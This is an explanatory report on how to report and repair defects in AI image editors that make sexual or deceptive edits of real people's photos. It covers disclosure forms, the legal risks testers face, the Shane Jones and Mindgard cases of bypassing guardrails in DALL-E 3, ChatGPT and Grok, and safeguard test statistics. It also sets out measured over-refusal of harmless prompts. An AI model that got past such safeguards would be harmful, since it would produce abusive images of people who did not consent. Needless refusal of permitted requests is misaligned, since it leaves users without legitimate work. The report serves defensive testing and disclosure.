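1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions. The fault has not yet caused harm, someone with bad intent could use it, and it does not involve sexual material showing a child.
2. The form uses the answers to choose its later questions. Because malicious use is possible, it includes questions about that. Only six fields are compulsory, though a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
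3. The researcher selects the affected products. The form brings up links to the relevant policies and suggests companies, security bodies and databases that might want the report.
4. The software generates a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can process it. The researcher can download this file and stop there, because by default the system stores nothing on its server.
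5. If she wants to send it, she picks the recipients. The system delivers the report through a direct software connection where one exists and through the organisation's official email address where it does not.

The common form would save the researcher hours, and three providers with the same fault could learn of it on the same day. They might still not accept the report, because the form does not change what they have agreed to repair. Google could direct her to the feedback button, and Meta could close the report because it does not concern security.

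Sending a report widely also tells more people how to misuse the editors before anyone has repaired them. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their system keeps no copy. The reporter still has to judge which recipients need the exact wording of the request and which need only a description.

Nobody has measured whether the form leads to more or faster repairs. In early sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found before. Their comments gave evidence about the form's usability and led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for some questions. The team leaves the form's effect on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. The nine developer representatives among the 49 experts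 came from Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA. No one from Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe or xAI took part, so the design may fit chatbots better than image editors.

### If the provider declines the report

If a provider refuses the report, the tester can send it to an organisation that accepts reports about any company's system. The tester's case is a hazard rather than an incident, which rules out CISA's form for security incidents and MITRE ATLAS, a project that records attacks on AI systems and takes only incidents. CERT/CC takes vulnerabilities, so its staff would first have to accept that an image editor's ability to undress people is a vulnerability. The AI Incident Database and AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, both accept hazards.

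An outside bounty may pay for reports that the providers exclude. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which sets the terms of Mozilla's bounty for generative AI, offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety guardrails. 0DIN also coordinates between the reporter and the affected company. The tester's plain sentence didn't bypass any guardrails, so 0DIN might not count it. The report would fit better if the editor had refused at first and then complied after she reworded the request.

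Anthropic has similarly expanded its bounty programme to include attacks on its models' safeguards, although only invited researchers can join. The programme covers the Claude models, not an image editor, but it shows that a developer can pay for jailbreak reports if it limits who may send them.

The databases can record the fault and help others recognise a pattern, but they cannot change the editor. An entry is public, so it could show people how to undress a stranger while the editor still complies. Before submitting one, the researcher should remove the wording of the request and the tester's pictures, and keep both in case the provider later accepts the report.

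## How to prepare a defect report, and what happened to those sent

The tester has 14 pictures from 20 sessions, and a researcher is ready to write to the companies that make the image editors. Whoever opens the report has to reproduce the result and decide how urgent it is, ideally without lengthy follow-up.

### What to put in the report

The table shows how the researcher might fill in ten essential items.

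| Item | In the tester's case | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Image editor in the company's consumer service, free account | One company may run several generators with different checks |
| Model version | The name shown in the menu, or "not shown" | A later version may behave differently |
| Access path | The company's own website, not its phone app or another firm's product | Safeguards may differ between them |
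| Country | United Kingdom | The law varies, and the product's settings may too |
| Date | Start and end of each session, with the time zone | Staff can find the sessions in their logs |
| Rule broken | The provider's exact wording and its effective date | The reviewer can compare the picture with the right rule |
| Rate of failure | 14 of 20 new sessions, with the same portrait and sentence | A single picture could be a fluke |
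| Who could be harmed | Anyone whose photograph a user has, with or without an account | The reviewer may otherwise consider only customers |
| Other systems affected | Two other editors, whose providers are receiving the same report | The companies may need to agree on a publication date |
| Plans to publish | Nothing before an agreed date, and never the wording of the request | The team knows how long it has |

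A provider may see the fault only if it uses the same access path as the researcher. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found problems in Copilot Designer, an image tool built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Jones said ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of them, although it used the same model. Someone at OpenAI who received a report naming only DALL-E 3 might have tried the request in ChatGPT and found nothing wrong. Longpre and colleagues add that some models have several modes, such as extended thinking, so the researcher should record the mode too.

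With only 20 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, but even at the lower figure, the editor has no effective check on this request. More sessions would narrow the range, but that precision isn't needed yet, and they would produce more sexual pictures of the tester.

The researcher should attach the exact request, the original portrait, any session numbers and one result, and offer to send the rest if staff ask. She should send the picture through the provider's upload form if it has one, because many people may read a general support inbox. If she doesn't know something, such as the model version, she should write "unknown" rather than guess, because a wrong guess could send an engineer to the wrong system.

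### Rating severity when the injured person is not a user

Security teams usually rate a fault by the damage it does to the system and its customers. The tester's finding looks trivial by that measure, since no data leaked and the customer got what he asked for. A reviewer can rate it more sensibly by treating the customer as the attacker and the person in the photograph as the victim.

Reviewers also commonly ask whether a victim must do something, such as open a link, for an attack to work. The office worker's colleague did nothing except appear on her firm's staff page. She cannot protect herself by changing a setting or avoiding the product, which should raise the severity rating.

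Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that severity ratings must separate harm to individuals from harm to society. The cases from earlier sections show why:

| Picture | Harm to the person shown | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague in her underwear | High, and hard to undo once copies spread | Low for one picture, but higher if the editor does this to anyone |
| Candidate in handcuffs, a week before the vote | Moderate | High until polling day |
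| Candidate arrested by officers in chicken costumes | Very low | Very low |

Averaging the two columns would make the first two pictures look moderate. A reviewer could instead start with the higher rating and raise it if the request takes no skill or usually works. The colleague's picture would go to the top of the queue, while the chickens would stay at the bottom even though they are just as easy to make. This is a rule of thumb, and a provider might reasonably give more weight to how many people are already making such pictures.

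The report should identify the victim plainly. The researcher might write that any user can make a sexual picture of anyone whose photograph they have, and that the person shown will not know. A reviewer who reads only that "users could be harmed" may think the victim is the person using the generator.

### Testing with consenting adults

A researcher should test sexual edits only on photographs of adults who have consented in writing. The consent should cover the photograph, the kind of request, the number of pictures, the companies that will receive them and the date by which everyone will delete them. The person photographed should be able to withdraw, and should look clearly adult because a generator may make people look younger than they are.

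Nobody should rerun the office worker's request with the colleague's portrait to prove her complaint, because each success would create another sexual picture of her. The provider's staff can instead look up the original session or test the same wording with a portrait of someone who has consented.

Consent is also a legal matter. In England and Wales it is an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who has not consented, and a separate offence to request one. A researcher there who used a stranger's photograph could therefore commit an offence by typing the request.

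### Sexual images of children

Researchers must never create, keep or send sexual images of children, even as evidence of a defect. If one appears unexpectedly, the tester should stop, take no screenshot and forward nothing. She should report it to the authorised hotline (the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK) and get legal advice about anything left on her device. The provider can find the session from a written note of the account and time.

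The company that detects the attempt may not be able to tell that the person meant well. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for making such images with Grok, in some cases after X reported the users to NCMEC. A researcher's account could trigger the same kind of report.

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that US federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can make child sexual abuse material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law, but testers who rely on that exemption could still face federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford made the same point about research and testing in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

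People sometimes cite a 2022 Justice Department policy as protection. Under it, prosecutors do not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't cover laws on child abuse images, and a later administration could withdraw it.

In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), OpenAI was still asking states to protect good-faith safety research and federal policymakers to provide clear protections for testing image models. It also asked states to make sure they can prosecute attempts to create abuse images even when a safeguard blocks the result. Lawmakers would need to adopt the protections and the attempt provision together, because a state that adopted only the attempt provision could expose a tester to prosecution for a request the generator had refused.

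The lack of an exemption also affects companies. Pfefferkorn says their testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face no such limits. Critics fear that an exemption would give offenders a cover story. Pfefferkorn would therefore limit it to a company's employees and contractors, which would help providers test their own products but leave out independent researchers.

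Users can report the risk of illegal pictures without making one. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. A report on sexual edits of consenting adults therefore gives the provider a reason to have its specialists examine child safety. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a July 2026 technique for auditing a model's harmful capabilities without generating any output, but an outsider using a hosted editor probably lacks the access it requires.

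### The UK scheme for authorised testers

Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. The government told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Ministers first proposed a power limited to testing for child abuse material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) set out plans to extend it to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, arguing that without continuous testing, developers cannot tell when safeguards fail.

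Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create prohibited material. The regulations may set conditions and fees for authorisation and set fines for breaches. The offences they can cover include creating, requesting and sharing intimate images of adults.

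The section does not protect a tester without regulations that cover the offence and an authorisation from the Secretary of State. A tester should see both before relying on the scheme. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A lone researcher may find it hard to qualify.

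Testers who download open-weight models face a further risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing a model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, though this part was not in force when the Act passed. The government's factsheet on the Act says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and that ministers can use the testing power to let suitable organisations possess such models.

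### What a company's promise covers

A company's safe harbour, its promise not to pursue good-faith testers, binds only that company. It does not prevent a prosecutor, or a person whose photograph the tester used without permission, from taking legal action.

OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", so the tester in the example could lose her account over her 20 sessions, even though she used her own portrait. She should therefore ask for written permission before testing and keep the reply. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that Congress should protect independent AI researchers by law, which would leave less to each company's discretion.

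### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) describes a report of his own that went badly. In early December 2023 he found a way past some of DALL-E 3's guardrails and reported it to Microsoft, his employer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did.

On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He wrote that the bypass still worked two weeks after he had found it. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted. He deleted it and says he never received an explanation.

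In January 2024, 404 Media reported on fake sexual images of Taylor Swift. The images were allegedly made by a group that shared ways around the guardrails of products such as Microsoft Designer, which also used DALL-E 3. Jones described this as the kind of abuse he had warned about, though nobody has shown that the group used the bypass he reported. On 30 January he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State.

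He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board on 6 March, and sent the board more than 200 worrying pictures. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further. Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels".

He had already reported to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, through an email address that reached five employees, with no tracking number and no known deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about Copilot Designer to the product team. If that is right, even a well-written report might never reach an engineer.

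Jones had raised several kinds of problem. The bypass was a narrow defect that could be reproduced and repaired. He also complained that the tool sometimes added sexualised women to pictures when the request mentioned nothing of the kind. OpenAI had disclosed that tendency in October 2023, so his complaint was useful as evidence that it persisted in Microsoft's product. His objections to political bias and pictures of underage drinking were more about what Microsoft should allow.

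His proposed remedies were just as broad. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer or, failing that, add warnings and raise the app's age rating. Those decisions were up to management, but engineers could have fixed the bypass without waiting for them. A separate report on the bypass would have made it easier to tell whether anyone had acted on it.

### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

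Mindgard is a British company that sells red-teaming, which means trying to make a model break its rules so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. The company gains publicity from finding failures in famous products, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation of its findings but not to dismiss them.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes how users could get around OpenAI's guardrails to create images of real or invented people in sexualised positions. Mindgard found the bypass on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. This gave OpenAI 22 days, about half of CERT/CC's usual 45, although the advisory does not give the method.

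OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Mindgard's researchers said an alternative approach still worked and showed the BBC a new picture they had made with it. OpenAI may well have blocked the original method, but the harm the fix was meant to prevent was still possible.

In May, Mindgard reported a second failure to OpenAI. In response to a simple request, ChatGPT would produce sexualised and violent pictures of invented adults, including some that suggested sexual violence. Mindgard received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they got around the block easily.

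OpenAI took further action after the BBC asked about the case, and said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". bdnews24 (2026) covered the story on 18 June. Mindgard said small changes to the request still produced worrying pictures. The BBC had seen some of the images and how the researchers obtained them, so Mindgard is not the only source for the original failure.

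In July, Mindgard told the news site Axios that Grok had the same weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused the request when Axios journalists tried it. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and sent a video of the request working. Both accounts could be true, since a generator that complies only occasionally can easily refuse several times in a row.

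Grok's maker did not respond to Axios. The company could argue that some of the pictures broke no rule, since its terms warn of sexual and violent output and its rules do not ban sexual pictures of invented adults. That argument would fail if users could also use the weakness to make pictures of real people, as Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, says they can.

### Acknowledgement, partial repair and shared failures

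Jones was referred elsewhere, and Mindgard got an automated message in reply to its May report. Neither reporter could tell from the response whether an engineer had read the report. A useful acknowledgement would include a reference number, the team responsible and a date for the next reply. Providers could send the first two automatically once they had sorted the report.

OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC's enquiry, but this does not show that only publicity gets results. Mindgard thinks OpenAI had already attempted a repair, so the enquiry may have sped up work that was under way. Someone outside the company would need its internal records to know whether it did.

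In both ChatGPT cases, a variant of the request still worked after the repair. This fits OpenAI's 2023 view that such failures are not discrete bugs, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models who was not involved, described the problem to the BBC as "a game of cat and mouse". It also fits a simpler explanation, that the engineers blocked too few versions of the request. Failure rates would help show which explanation is right, and that matters for the next repair. A fall from 70% to 2% would be a considerable improvement, even though a determined researcher could still produce a picture for a journalist.

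The failures involved more than one company. Copilot Designer and ChatGPT used the same OpenAI model, so Jones had to deal with both OpenAI and the company that had built Copilot Designer. ChatGPT and Grok run on models from rival companies, yet Mindgard reported the same weakness in both. By then, OpenAI had known about it for roughly two months. If somebody had sent Grok's maker a report in May, its engineers could have started work before the story appeared.

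These four cases are weak evidence of how providers usually behave. They became known because the people who found the failures went to officials or journalists, and three of the four come from one company that sells testing. The press would have had much less to write about if a provider had replied the same day and repaired its editor. Nobody can use the cases to estimate how many reports go unanswered or to rank OpenAI against Microsoft. Providers would first have to publish how many reports they receive, how long a human takes to reply and how many repairs pass a retest.

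### How many attempts a retest needs

Suppose the provider tells the researcher that the editor now refuses sexual edits. She repeats the tester's 20 sessions and gets 20 refusals. The editor has clearly improved, but its failure rate could still be nearly 14%.

After 299 independent attempts without a failure, an editor's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This means that an editor that failed 1% of the time or more would have at most a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, just under 5%, of getting through all 299 attempts without a failure.

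| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Attempts needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean attempts. Three divided by 299 is almost exactly 1%.

A test that allows for one failure needs 473 attempts to support the same claim about a 1% rate. The researcher should choose the number of attempts before she starts, because continuing after a bad result until the figures improve will overstate the confidence.

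### Why varied wording matters more than repetition

The calculation assumes that the attempts represent the requests people make. Sending the same sentence 299 times measures only how the editor treats that sentence. An engineer could quickly block that sentence, and the editor would then pass the test even though a paraphrase still worked.

Suppose a repaired editor always complies with 5% of the ways people might phrase the request and always refuses the rest. The researcher chooses her wordings at random from all of them and has 299 attempts to spend:

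| Test | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| One wording, 299 times | 95% |
| 23 wordings, 13 times each | 31% |
| 299 wordings, once each | Less than one in a million |

In the first test she would probably report a failure rate below 1% when the real one was 5%. Only the number of different wordings matters in this example, because repeating a wording adds no information. Real image editors are less consistent, as the conflicting results from Grok suggest, so it is worth repeating each wording a few times.

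Besides varying the wording, the researcher should use portraits of several consenting adults and test each access path named in the report. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends covering several languages and changing tactics while staying within the law. That advice concerns child safety, but an English-only check on sexual edits of adults would also miss any failures that occur only in other languages.

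An outsider is usually the wrong person to run hundreds of attempts, because she may break the provider's terms and each failure produces another sexual picture of someone who volunteered. The provider can run the test on its own system with consenting staff, then give her the number of wordings, attempts and failures, the model version, and the date.

Someone reporting a defect can make the retest harder to pass without repairing the defect by holding back some of the prompt wordings. If she collects 30, she can report 20, tell the provider that she is keeping ten, and hand those over once the engineers say the repair is ready. If the image editor refuses the first 20 but accepts several of the other ten, the engineers have blocked only the reported examples and still have to repair the defect.

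## Repair by blocking requests and outputs

A provider that accepts the tester's report will most likely add or tighten a check so that the image editor refuses the request or withholds the finished picture. OpenAI describes its checks and a test of them in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a successor on 4 November, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it. The figures below therefore show how one recent set of safeguards performed, and ChatGPT may behave differently today.

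### What each check can detect

Images 2.5 has four safeguards. The first is a language model that screens each request against OpenAI's policy before the image model starts work. The second and third use another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, to check the user's text and pictures and later the finished picture. The fourth analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together and is meant to find malicious edits.

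The table applies each kind of check to two earlier cases, on the assumption that the check makes no mistakes.

| Material examined | Colleague in her underwear | Collapsed railway bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | A sexual edit of somebody, perhaps an invented woman | An ordinary request for damage |
| Uploaded photograph alone | An ordinary staff portrait | An ordinary bridge |
| Photograph and request together | A sexual edit of what looks like a real person | Invented damage to what looks like a real bridge, for an unknown purpose |
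| Finished picture alone | A woman in underwear, who may be a model in a catalogue | What looks like a news photograph |

Only the combined analysis can reliably recognise either picture as an edit of a real photograph. A check on the finished picture is good at finding nudity or blood, but a skilful deceptive edit contains nothing unusual for it to detect. No check can detect the false caption that the user adds afterwards.

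*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to examine the prompt and the image together. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, was tested on 500 harmful generated images, including faked records and screens. It recognised 14.6% of them as harmful from the image alone and 43% when it also had the prompt. The images were generated from text prompts alone, but the same reasoning applies to edits of uploaded photographs.

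### OpenAI's test of Images 2.5

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them through the whole system. Each attempt ended with a safe image, a block, or a forbidden image shown to the user. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a forbidden image being shown, for the previous model and for the two versions of the new one, Sunburst and Flare.

| Category | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
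|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Most of the rates fell, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The percentages probably reflect very few forbidden pictures. The political percentages are consistent with three from the old model and one from Sunburst on 282 prompts, and the sexual percentages with four from the old model and one from Sunburst on 193 prompts.

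OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two versions gave different results. If Sunburst had corrected failures on three of the sexual prompts and failed on no new ones, the p-value would be 2 × (½)³, or 0.25. If two equally safe versions differed on three prompts, all three differences would favor the same version a quarter of the time. Meeting OpenAI's threshold of 0.05 would take at least six corrected failures, even with no new ones.

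The test did find a statistically significant change in the results for the other prompts. With Sunburst, 77.0% of them produced a safe picture, up from 75.2%, and the safeguards blocked 21.9%, down from 23.1%. OpenAI made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few of its significant results may be due to chance.

The test's rates for the "sexual" and "other" categories don't show how often ChatGPT would undress the person in an uploaded portrait, as in the colleague's case. "Other" covers compromising depictions of real people, but also religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on an image. Some sexual edits of real people may be in the sexual category instead. A provider that had repaired this fault would therefore need to test for it and report the results separately.

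Software labelled the results, and OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, from April, reported that 27 of 3,112 hostile prompts, or 0.9%, led to a forbidden image that the safeguards would have missed. In September OpenAI put the rate for the same model at 1.64%, so the prompts, the labels or the safeguards must have changed in between. Comparing April's 0.9% with Sunburst's 1.09% would therefore wrongly suggest that the newer model had done worse than Images 2.0.

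The rates also don't describe ordinary traffic, because most people never try to get forbidden images. Small rates still matter at OpenAI's scale, since people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 100,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, there would be 40,000 such requests a week, and at 1.09% about 436 would succeed. The one in 100,000 is an invented figure, which OpenAI could replace with a real one from its logs.

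### How much the checks catch

If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, the card's figures imply that Sunburst's safeguards stopped roughly 95% of forbidden pictures (21.9 blocked and 1.09 shown out of every 22.99).

That is only an illustration, because a request refused at the start never produces a picture to judge. Some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures. If half would have, the safeguards caught about 91%.

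The April card has a better measurement because OpenAI let the model finish the images, had a grader judge them, and then worked out which checks would have stopped the forbidden ones. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
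| Judged forbidden | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the check on prompts | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The measured 96.1% is close to the 95% estimate for Sunburst, though the two come from different models and tests.

Using both checks catches more forbidden pictures than using either alone, but fewer than multiplying their error rates would suggest. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 2.9%, or 20 pictures. Both missed 27, so pictures that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other.

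Thinking mode had much weaker checks but almost the same final result. OpenAI explains that it trained this mode to turn hostile requests into safe pictures, which left fewer forbidden pictures to catch. A provider that reports only its catch rate could therefore make a safer model look worse. A more useful measure is the share of requests that end with a forbidden picture on the user's screen.

### How many attempts a user would need

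If each attempt on Sunburst had an independent 1.09% chance of producing a forbidden picture, the chance of getting at least one would pass 50% at the 64th attempt (1 − 0.9891⁶⁴), which a patient user could reach in an afternoon.

But 1.09% is an average over many prompts. Perhaps 1.09% of the prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who repeated one prompt 64 times would then get 64 forbidden pictures or none. OpenAI may also suspend an account long before the 64th attempt.

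The same distinction separates the card's 1.09% from the 50% success rate that OpenAI's bounty requires for reports of hijacked agents. The bounty's threshold measures how often one attack works when repeated, while the card's figure is the share of varied prompts that worked. A single request could succeed in seven sessions out of ten, as the tester's did, and hardly affect that share. A provider should not reject her report just because the provider's published rate is low.

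### What other providers and outside testers report

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, for April 2024 to April 2025, describes filters on prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs, but not how often they fail, which gives outsiders less to judge. The company's moderators review flagged material and a sample of what the filters let through. The company could use that sample to estimate the filters' miss rate, and publishing the estimate would not reveal how to get past them.

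Outside tests have produced much less favourable results than OpenAI's own. Zhu and colleagues wrote 669 requests for images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as fabricated evidence, imitation login screens and posters with dangerous medical advice. They sent the requests to 11 generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI, ByteDance and the Wan team. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of them.

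OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused 5.38% of the harmful requests, the most of any model tested. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused 1.05%, and Google's four models refused between 2.5% and 3%. Three AI judges then rated from 1 to 5 how fully each picture carried out the request. When GPT Image 2 complied, its pictures scored highest, averaging 4.93. Human raters checked 300 of the pictures and largely agreed with the AI judges.

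OpenAI's own figures could still be correct despite these results, because OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted pictures that served a harmful purpose, some of which may break no provider's rule. A generator can also have strong checks for nudity and weak ones for forged records, which contain no nudity or blood, only text and a layout that people trust. Fabricated evidence was the least convincing kind of picture in the test, with an average usability of 3.57 out of 5, so the low refusal rate somewhat overstates the danger from forgeries.

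Another independent evaluation, *A Safety Report*, tested image generators with an existing set of risky prompts called T2ISafety. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results in 52% of cases and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 in 40%. Nano Banana Pro often altered the prompt to make the picture milder. Seedream either blocked the request or, when its filter failed, tended to produce something very disturbing. Total failure rates don't show this difference in severity, which matters when deciding which fault to repair first.

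Recent evidence on election pictures mostly shows how easily testers succeed, as with NewsGuard's 80% in October. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that every tool the Brennan Center tried made at least a fair number of deceptive images or other media, but he gave no failure rates. Norden believes the ChatGPT model that refused to forge a federal document was a thinking model; an instant model then completed it. OpenAI's April figures are consistent with that experience. Standard mode produced forbidden pictures about three times as often as thinking mode before the checks took effect.

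*Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that 41% of 160 test runs on four generators produced election disinformation, as the Center defined it. The companies have since replaced most of those models, so the results are out of date.

There is less evidence on images of real people. Zhu and colleagues and *A Safety Report* both tested images made from written prompts, so neither measured what an editor does with a stranger's photograph. If a provider tested its editor on photographs of consenting staff and published the rate, people like the colleague would learn far more than they can from an average over every kind of forbidden image.

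### Harmless requests that the checks refuse

A generator that refused every request would get a perfect score in OpenAI's test. The card does not include figures on how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, so readers cannot tell from it how much the safeguards behind the low failure rates hinder ordinary users.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off. They used AI models to write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They then turned each prompt into a harmful counterpart. They tested four image models, including DALL-E 3, which they tested through both OpenAI's developer interface and the ChatGPT website.

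| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts that produced a harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 17.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 42.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

The categories and models that blocked more harm usually refused more harmless requests too (rank correlation 0.898). DALL-E 3's website let through about half as many harmful pictures as its developer interface, but refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter rules on the website because it served a wider public.

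Some refusals did little to improve safety. On prompts about individuals' private information, the website refused 88% of the harmless ones and 93% of the harmful ones. On illegal activities, it refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. It rejected a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic scene of criminals doing the same. Its refusals seem to have depended more on alarming words in the prompt than on what the picture would show.

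These models are old, and even at the time the rates overstated how often they refused users' harmless requests, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model was likely to refuse. Today's generators probably refuse harmless requests less often, because a model that refuses 5% of requests for forged records and dangerous instructions is unlikely to refuse half of all harmless requests that sound alarming.

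*T2LSC-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence of how filters affect ordinary use. It tested how accurately six generators follow instructions, giving each 1,200 requests that were not meant to provoke refusals. Filters blocked 24 requests to GPT-image-1.5, 16 to Qwen-Image-2.0 and none to the other four models. All the blocked requests were for a Disney storefront. The filters may have been set up to protect a trademark. If so, the blocks were a drawback of the rule rather than mistakes by the filter.

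### When a block counts as a repair

To repair the fault the tester reported, the provider has to block sexual edits of uploaded portraits, however the user words the request, and still let people change a jacket or a background. Four possible changes differ in how nearly they achieve this.

| Change | What it stops | What can still get through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked phrase | Requests that use the phrase | Synonyms, descriptions and other languages | Little work, but it refuses harmless uses of the phrase |
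| Retrained or redefined classifier | Most wordings of the same request | Requests unlike those used to develop it, or with a hidden purpose | Training and testing, plus some wrongful refusals |
| Altered output, such as a cartoon | The realistic version | The same scene as a drawing, which another tool may make realistic | Satirists and illustrators lose realism |
| Removed feature | Every use of the feature in that product | Other products that still have it | Every legitimate use |

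Blocking a phrase is a reasonable emergency measure while engineers work on something better, but the provider should keep the report open. In 2024 Midjourney blocked pictures of presidential candidates, and testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate got around the block. Dawn reported that slightly changing the punctuation was sometimes enough, and that describing a candidate instead of naming him also worked. Mindgard's retests of ChatGPT suggest that newer repairs can also be too narrow.

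A better classifier is usually the most convincing repair, and building one doesn't always require retraining. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge finished images under a general safety policy, and it caught 62.6% of the harmful ones. They then had it answer four questions for each of five harmful uses: whether the image contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the visual form supported it, and whether anything in the image made it harmless. With these questions, it caught 90.8%. Five specialised safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44%.

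The new method needed an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one, a modest increase given the gain. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the questions covered the same five uses from which Zhu and colleagues had built their test, and professional image forgers would not limit themselves to those uses.

The method wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless pictures, but with so few pictures the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, a check on all 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools would wrongly block up to 60 million of them. A provider needs to test a new output check on far more harmless pictures before switching it on for everyone.

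OpenAI says its ban on election interference still applies to the cartoons it now makes of such scenes, so someone who uses one to mislead voters is breaking the rules. Switching to cartoons would be a poor repair in the colleague's case, because a cartoon of her in her underwear would still humiliate her.

Altering the request before generating an image has a similar drawback. When Cheng and colleagues had an AI model reword harmless prompts that had been refused, only 66% of those about sexual subjects and 44% of those about illegal activities kept their original meaning. Users may not realize that their request was changed, so a provider that alters prompts should tell them.

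Removing a feature is the surest way to stop its misuse within one product. A provider could stop accepting photographs of people, which would prevent users from undressing colleagues in the editor but would also block passport photos, haircut previews and restored family portraits. That seems excessive as a permanent answer to the tester's report, but it is defensible for a few days if the editor is producing thousands of sexual pictures and no working check exists yet. Refusing only sexual edits of uploaded portraits would block far fewer legitimate edits, but the provider would then depend on a classifier to recognise the sexual ones.

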